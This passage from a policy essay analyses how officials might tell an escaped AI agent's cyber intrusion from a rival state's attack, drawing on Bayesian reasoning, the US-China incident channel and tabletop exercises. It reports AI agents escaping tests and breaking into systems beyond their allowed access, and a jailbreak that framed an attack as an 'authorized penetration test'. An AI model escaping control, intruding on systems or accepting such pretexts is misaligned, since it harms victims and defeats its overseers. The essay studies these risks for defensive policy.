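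However, a government can be legally responsible for something it never ordered. Malik and colleagues argue that a military cyber command's acts count as the state's own, even when an autonomous system carries them out. It is less clear whether this covers a system that escaped during a test, before being deployed. The standard for holding a state responsible for a private company's acts is much harder to meet. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets did not make a state responsible for what the group did. A government whose military AI escaped might therefore admit the escape, be believed, and still be liable, which gives it a reason to blame a private company or say nothing.

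### Would anyone believe that the AI acted alone?

A guilty government has a motive to claim that its AI acted alone, so the claim by itself should hardly change an investigator's mind. Suppose 1,000 intrusions are traced to a rival's territory, of which 900 were ordered and 100 were accidents. If the rival claims an accident in 540 of the ordered cases and 90 of the real accidents, only 90 of its 630 claims are true. Its claim therefore raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10 per cent to 14 per cent.

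Suppose the rival also provides evidence that a guilty government could rarely produce. If it can do so in 50 of the accidents and only 45 of the ordered cases, the chance of an accident rises to 53 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they show why the claim needs evidence that is hard to fake.

A warning from the developer before the victim has noticed anything is fairly good evidence of an accident, because a government that is spying successfully has little reason to tell the victim. A warning that comes after the victim has found the intruder is much weaker evidence, because a guilty government might by then want a cover story. But an innocent developer may also be late. OpenAI recognised its own agents a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

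The laboratory's logs would be more persuasive, because the victim could compare the commands in them with its own records. But a guilty government would also have the real commands, and could release them unchanged after rewriting the instructions that prompted them. The victim could not check those instructions, which are the most important part of the logs.

A laboratory could make its logs more credible by depositing hashes of them with a trusted foreign body every day. If it later changed an instruction in the logs, the hash would no longer match, but this would not expose a false instruction that spies had prepared in advance as a cover. Records held by companies outside the rival state's control, such as a foreign cloud host or inference provider, would be stronger evidence.

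Outside experts could also rerun the same model in a copy of the test environment, with the instructions that the rival says it had, and count how often it escaped and attacked similar targets. Anthropic used such replays to study its own models. If the model escaped in one run out of ten, the rival's story would be plausible. Thousands of runs without an escape would count against that story, but an AI might escape only under rare conditions. Few governments would lend a secret hacking model to a rival's experts.

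Finally, investigators could question the staff. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons, and that the committee be able to privately question the people who reviewed the decision. They argue that a false written statement is easy to produce, but that it is hard for several people to maintain the same false story under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this in secret oversight. Of the six national committees they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, and China has no comparable body. A foreign government would also have to trust a committee it could not question.

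### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to create a way to warn each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

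Both governments announced an agreement within a week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. One sentence in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the two countries to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

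Huxiu connects the agreement with a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. Neither government has said that the near miss led to the channel, and Huxiu infers the connection from the dates. The case shows that an AI's error can bring two governments close to a confrontation before anyone checks it, although it did not involve an intrusion.

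In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In late September, Huxiu had described the channel as still a concept. The two sides had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone.

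That threshold will affect how much each government believes the other. If it is high, the first alert either side receives may concern a break-in at a defence ministry, and officials will have no earlier alerts by which to judge the sender's honesty. If the governments also reported minor escapes, each could check the other's account when little was at stake.

Bessent has spoken of each side using the channel to warn the other about its own models. But in most of the known cases, the developer did not yet know that its AI had broken into anything, so it could not have sent a warning. A victim may therefore need to ask the other side whether an intruder is an escaped AI, and to send markers for that country's developers to search for. Neither government has said whether the channel will carry such questions, or whether the side that receives one must search for an answer.

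## Rogue AI or a rival's new weapon: how officials weigh the oddities

Officials may have to decide who was behind an odd intrusion before any AI developers have searched their own logs or any foreign government has answered questions. They would have only the intrusion's unusual features and a list of suspects. Even if they reason correctly, they can reach the wrong conclusion, because evidence that fits a rogue AI much better than a rival state may still make them more certain that the rival did it.

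### How odd evidence can strengthen the wrong conclusion

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. For each explanation, the analyst multiplies its starting probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities. If S, C and R stand for a rival state, criminals and a rogue AI, and E for the evidence, the rule for the state is:

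P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S) / [P(S) × P(E given S) + P(C) × P(E given C) + P(R) × P(E given R)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An unknown intruder has broken into a defence ministry's research network. At first, the ministry's analysts put the chance that it is a rival state's work at 80 per cent, criminals' at 19 and a rogue AI's at 1. They then discover that the intruder worked day and night at machine speed, put great effort into files of little value and asked for nothing. They would expect this combination in 10 per cent of state intrusions, 2 per cent of criminal ones and 60 per cent of rogue-AI ones.

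The three products are 0.0800 for the state, 0.0038 for criminals and 0.0060 for the rogue AI, which add up to 0.0898. Dividing each by that total gives the state about 89 per cent, the rogue AI 7 and criminals 4. The evidence was six times as likely with a rogue AI behind the intrusion as with a state, yet the state's probability rose because the evidence counts mainly against criminals. Their probability fell by about 15 percentage points, while the state's rose by 9 and the rogue AI's by 6.

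The analysts' reasoning is sound. If their figures are accurate, they will be right about the state in about nine out of ten such cases. In the rest, careful reasoning will have made them more confident in the wrong answer, and some of those intruders will be rogue AIs.

The result depends heavily on whether the analysts considered a rogue AI at all, and how seriously.

| Starting list | Rival state | Criminals | Rogue AI |
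|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI at 1% | 80% → 89% | 19% → 4% | 1% → 7% |
| Rogue AI left out | 81% → 95% | 19% → 5% | Not considered |
| Rogue AI at 10% | 72% → 53% | 18% → 3% | 10% → 44% |

The difference between 89 and 95 per cent matters in practice. A 7 per cent chance of a rogue AI is enough to justify asking AI developers to search their records, which analysts who never thought of a rogue AI would have no reason to do.

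Analysts who left out rogue AI and considered only states and criminals should have expected evidence this strange in about 8.5 per cent of intrusions, or one in twelve. That surprise is their one warning that the list of explanations may be incomplete. It doesn't show in the result of Bayes' rule, though, because the final division makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent however badly every explanation fits. An agency that investigates hundreds of intrusions a year will also see plenty of one-in-twelve oddities with ordinary causes, and it can't rethink its list every time.

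### Where the new weapon comes in

The 80 per cent for a rival state includes both the chance that its spies are working in their familiar way and the chance that they have a new AI capability. Suppose the analysts give the familiar methods 72 per cent and a new capability 8 per cent, and would expect the oddities in 5 per cent of ordinary operations and 55 per cent of those using the new capability. The overall chance of seeing the oddities if a rival state is responsible is then 10 per cent, the same as before.

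The evidence lowers the probability of ordinary spying from 72 to 40 per cent and raises the probability of a new rival weapon from 8 to 49 per cent, making the weapon the most likely single explanation. Analysts could reach this conclusion without any prejudice against the rival beyond any already in their starting figures.

They could also reach it by a bad argument. Suppose the analysts had not considered a new capability beforehand, but the oddities persuade them that the rival must have one. They decide that any state intrusion had a 55 per cent chance of producing this evidence, but leave the state's starting probability at 80 per cent. The probability of a state then rises to 98 per cent, and that of a rogue AI ends at 1 per cent, almost where it started. The analysts learned nothing from the oddities because they inferred the capability from them and then used it to explain them.

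Officials can avoid this by writing down in advance how likely the rival is to have such a capability. Since the Chinese campaign of September 2025, nobody can put that chance near zero, so the argument that uses this advance estimate has also become stronger.

### Counting the same clue three times

Speed, round-the-clock activity and extreme thoroughness may all result from a machine doing the work, so they may not be three separate clues. Once an analyst knows that a machine is doing the work, these features add little further evidence.

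An analyst who missed that the three features are related might apply the figures of 10, 2 and 60 per cent once for each feature. The probability of a rogue AI would then rise from 1 per cent to 73 per cent. If the analyst had left rogue AI off the list, the probability of a state would rise to 99.8 per cent. Counting related features as independent therefore makes the analyst overconfident in whichever explanation already fits best.

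A second source of evidence helps only if it could have turned out differently. For example, the instructions in a developer's logs may include a spy's order or just an ordinary test, and officials can't tell which from the intruder's speed.

### What starting figure is reasonable?

In July 2025, officials investigating an intrusion would have put the initial probability of a rogue AI close to zero. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a meeting of about fifty specialists that month. Some of them worried that AI agents might learn to get around safeguards that blocked their goals. This had happened only in controlled experiments, not in real cyber incidents, but a year later OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

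The 2026 incidents made a rogue AI a realistic suspect, but known cases of people misusing AI for hacking still far outnumber them. If an analyst knows only that an intrusion involved an AI, a starting estimate of 1 or 2 per cent that the AI was rogue is therefore defensible.

A starting probability of 10 per cent for a rogue AI would be too high for most intrusions but might be reasonable for some, such as one in which the intruder opened only files about AI tests. With the same evidence as before, a starting probability of about 12 per cent would make the rogue AI and the state equally likely. Two competent analysts could therefore agree about every oddity and still name different culprits if one started at 2 per cent and the other at 15.

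### Reasons to expect analysts to blame the rival they already fear

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The timing, the targets and the route all suggested Iraq, and senior officials took seriously the idea that it was trying to disrupt the deployment. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had been coaching them.

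The officials had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had a motive, and an attack at that moment would have made sense. But their case rested mostly on the crisis, and the same intrusions in a quiet month would have looked like the work of amateurs. The investigators corrected the mistake within about four weeks by tracing the connections to the teenagers' homes, which they could not do with a rogue AI because it has no home.

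Analysts who fear a particular rival usually have good reasons. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government networks faced an average of 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day in 2025. It also describes a Chinese contractor group that operated from 2018 to 2026 and built an automated platform for scanning networks. The group worked for a firm whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. State hackers were therefore already scanning networks tirelessly and on a huge scale before anyone gave the job to AI agents.

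Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026, which the Israeli security firm Dream called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not tell which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not name a source.

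Lee discusses the attack as part of China's campaign against Taiwan, and he may well be right, since the targets fit. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by falsely calling the attack an "authorized penetration test", meaning a break-in the owner has agreed to. But Anthropic's escaped models really were taking a test, so an analyst can call such wording a lie only after deciding that nobody was running one. Dream may have had other grounds for ruling out a test.

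An accident can even become part of the case against a rival. *Red Kraken*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens with OpenAI's unintended break-in at Hugging Face and a speech by Xi Jinping about leading a new global AI order. It calls both events harbingers of a new age of cyber strategy. The rest of the essay is about defending the United States against China.

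The step is logical, because China could deliberately do what OpenAI's agents did by accident. But the essay then recommends that intelligence agencies keep extensive lists of warning signs that adversaries are adopting AI, and it proposes no similar list for escaped AI systems. Analysts with only the first kind of list could easily take an unexplained AI intrusion as a sign of an adversary using AI.

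Analysts' jobs also incline them to suspect a rival state. Intelligence agencies commonly assign analysts to particular countries, and an analyst who has studied one rival for years will find it easier to imagine that rival's next step than a failed AI test at an unknown company. The analyst would also look worse for missing a real attack by that rival than for wrongly suspecting the rival for a week.

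### Reasons to expect them to look elsewhere

Oddities have also helped analysts avoid blaming the wrong state. Kaspersky found the forged header in Olympic Destroyer partly because the attack didn't fit North Korea's usual motives and tactics. Analysts would find many such mismatches in a rogue AI's behaviour.

Investigators have also had a precedent since July 2026, when the Hugging Face incident taught them to consider a company that has lost control of a test, much as Solar Sunrise had taught them to consider teenagers. Asking the main AI developers to search their logs takes a victim far less effort than most investigations of a state. The request commits nobody to a theory, so even an analyst who is fairly sure the rival is guilty can agree to it.

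Governments are often slow to accuse anyone in public, which leaves time for such checks. Taiwan had strong reason to suspect China in July but named nobody when it confirmed the intrusion.

This optimism is more justified for some intrusions than for others. If the victim is a company and the AI belongs to a developer in a friendly country, someone will probably ask the developer and get an answer. A defence ministry may be reluctant to tell private companies what the intruder saw. If it does ask and the developers find nothing, officials may become more confident in blaming the rival, even if the search was incomplete.

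Recognising that an intruder is an AI also does not make investigators doubt that a state sent it. Taiwan's ministry and Dream both knew they were dealing with AI agents, but the suspicion of China remained. The 2026 incidents coincided with a wave of AI attacks by governments and criminals, so defenders have learned about both at once.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people with experience of government had to judge whether a rival or a rogue AI was responsible. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials, and one of the four groups was made up entirely of such officials. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group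 that advises the president in a crisis.

Each session lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the scenario, the government was considering both military action against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents.

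All four groups discussed the most likely culprit, considering China, terrorists and a rogue AI, among others. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each suspect, whether anyone changed their mind, or whether players treated the attacks in other countries as a reason to doubt that China was behind them. They summarise the discussion under the heading "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?", which mentions only China. RAND's analysts chose that wording, so it does not show what proportion of players had China in mind.

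The report is clearer about what depended on the answer. Players thought that several of the best responses ruled one another out.

| Suspected culprit | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
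| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |
| Anyone | Strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military systems, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so officials who mistook a rogue AI's intrusions for a Chinese attack would drive away the government whose help they most needed. The actions in the last row are useful because officials can take them before they know whether the intruder is a rogue AI or China.

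Fear of another attack strongly affected the players, who said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures. That uncertainty is greatest in the first hours, when attribution is also least reliable. They also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the confusion, so even players who believed a rogue AI was responsible had a reason to watch rival states closely.

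Players asked for ways to find the owner of an AI agent quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a private line to China for discussing rogue AIs, more than a year before the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. So they understood that a strange attack might have no state behind it. But the exercise was part of a series about advanced AI, and the scenario had already mentioned AI agents, hints that a real committee might not get.

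In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, so they did not have to work this out or decide whether to believe it. OpenAI and Hugging Face took about a week to identify the intruders in a case where both companies cooperated, and the RubyGems case took four months. The hardest part of a real crisis might come in the period the game skipped, with advisers disagreeing over partial evidence while the rival denied everything.

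### What the exercises leave untested

Most similar exercises tell the players who the attacker is. RAND followed Robot Insurgency with Cyber Surprise, which it ran six times and reported in 2026. Its players faced a sudden Chinese advance in AI hacking, so they could discuss how to respond without first deciding whether they were dealing with a rival's new weapon.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 players acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

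CSIS held its exercise with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An AI trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing in a simulated crisis over Taiwan.

| Exercise | Runs | Attacker | When players knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents | Second turn |
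| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China, with a new AI capability | Part of the premise |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals misusing AI models | Part of the premise |
| Red Kraken | 1 | China | Part of the premise |

Only four of these 14 sessions left the attacker's identity open, and only for the first turn. Officials who take part in such exercises get much more practice responding to a Chinese attack than questioning whether an attack is Chinese.

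The European sessions still help show how officials would treat a developer's word. The players could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A government whose favourite AI company had lost control of an agent would be in the same position, and might be slow to tell a foreign victim. Shamir and colleagues also found that, without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

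Role-play is good at revealing which facts people ask for and which decisions depend on them. RAND uses it in roughly this way, and RAND's finding that the responses conflict is convincing because anyone can follow the reasoning. Role-play is much weaker evidence of how often officials would name the wrong culprit, because players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. They also know that the designers have prepared a twist, which makes an unusual culprit easier to believe. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in this scenario and made small changes between runs.

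The sample is also small. Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, but they talked in four groups, and one persuasive former official can sway a whole group. The game therefore provides only four observations of what groups conclude, and RAND did not publish those conclusions.

An exercise could test more directly whether people make this mistake. Organisers would give several groups the same intrusion logs, but tell only half of them that an AI might have escaped. Each player would write down a probability for every suspect before any discussion and again at the end. The organisers would tell some groups that the culprit was a rogue AI, tell others that it was a rival, and never tell the rest. The first answers would show whether the oddities alone made players suspect a rogue AI, and the second would show whether discussion helped or pushed them back towards the rival.

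### The outages of November 2026

A week of computer failures in the United States gave a partial view of how real officials behave. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. On 11 November an outage disrupted Microsoft's email and office services around the world. On the 13th a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase's banking services had problems on the 16th. On the 17th Apple and Marriott had outages, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network it uses for classified communication.

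Members of the public and politicians of both parties feared that foreign adversaries were secretly behind the failures (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). People on social media also worried about AI (McMillan, 2026, *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*). *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) describes shoppers panic-buying essentials and rumours of a coming blackout.

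On 17 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not an attack. The next day the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that, as far as the government could tell, no foreign actor had orchestrated them. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said the bureau's cyber teams had been involved from the first day and had found no sign of malicious activity.

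This counts somewhat against the view that officials automatically blame surprises on a rival. They faced a frightening cluster of failures, a worried public and several hostile states, yet blamed none of those states. But their task was easier than investigating an intrusion would be, because each organisation could examine its own systems and find a fault. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan to a software bug and Apple to an internal update. Officials investigating an obvious break-in can't explain it without an intruder.

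They also had a political reason to be reassuring. The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) describes growing criticism of the government's response. Admitting that a foreign state had grounded the country's aircraft would have made that criticism worse. In a dispute with China, the same government might gain more by accusing China.

The failures also show how a shared cause can look like coordination. AI tools had been finding software flaws quickly, and organisations were rushing to install fixes, some of which broke other things. Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to this rush, after an alert about PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Several failures caused by the same rush to patch are not independent signs of an attack, just as an AI intruder's speed and long hours are not independent signs of who sent it.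 Patching doesn't explain every outage that week, though, and the officials also blamed ageing equipment.

The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) rules out a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity and a "malign actor", but these categories would not clearly include an AI agent that brought down a network while trying to finish an ordinary task. Raia's statement was broad enough to cover such an agent, and Microsoft specifically said that its outage had not come from "AI / agents". There is no sign that a rogue AI caused any of the failures, but the White House's wording suggests that officials were still thinking mainly about deliberate attacks.

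McMillan points to the opposite danger, that the number of AI-driven attacks and software updates makes real threats hard to pick out. If an AI agent had crashed a company's servers that week, as OpenAI's agents crashed their own package server in July, the staff might have blamed a bad update and restarted the machines without accusing a rival or learning about the agent.

There was one confirmed intrusion that month. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system for collecting and analysing publicly available information. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that it was unclear who was responsible. A foreign intelligence service is the natural first suspect because it would want to know what interests the CIA. An AI agent researching a question might also try to get into a store of useful information, as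 OpenAI's agent did with Australia's Medicare portal. Investigators could ask AI developers about that possibility while still suspecting a foreign service.
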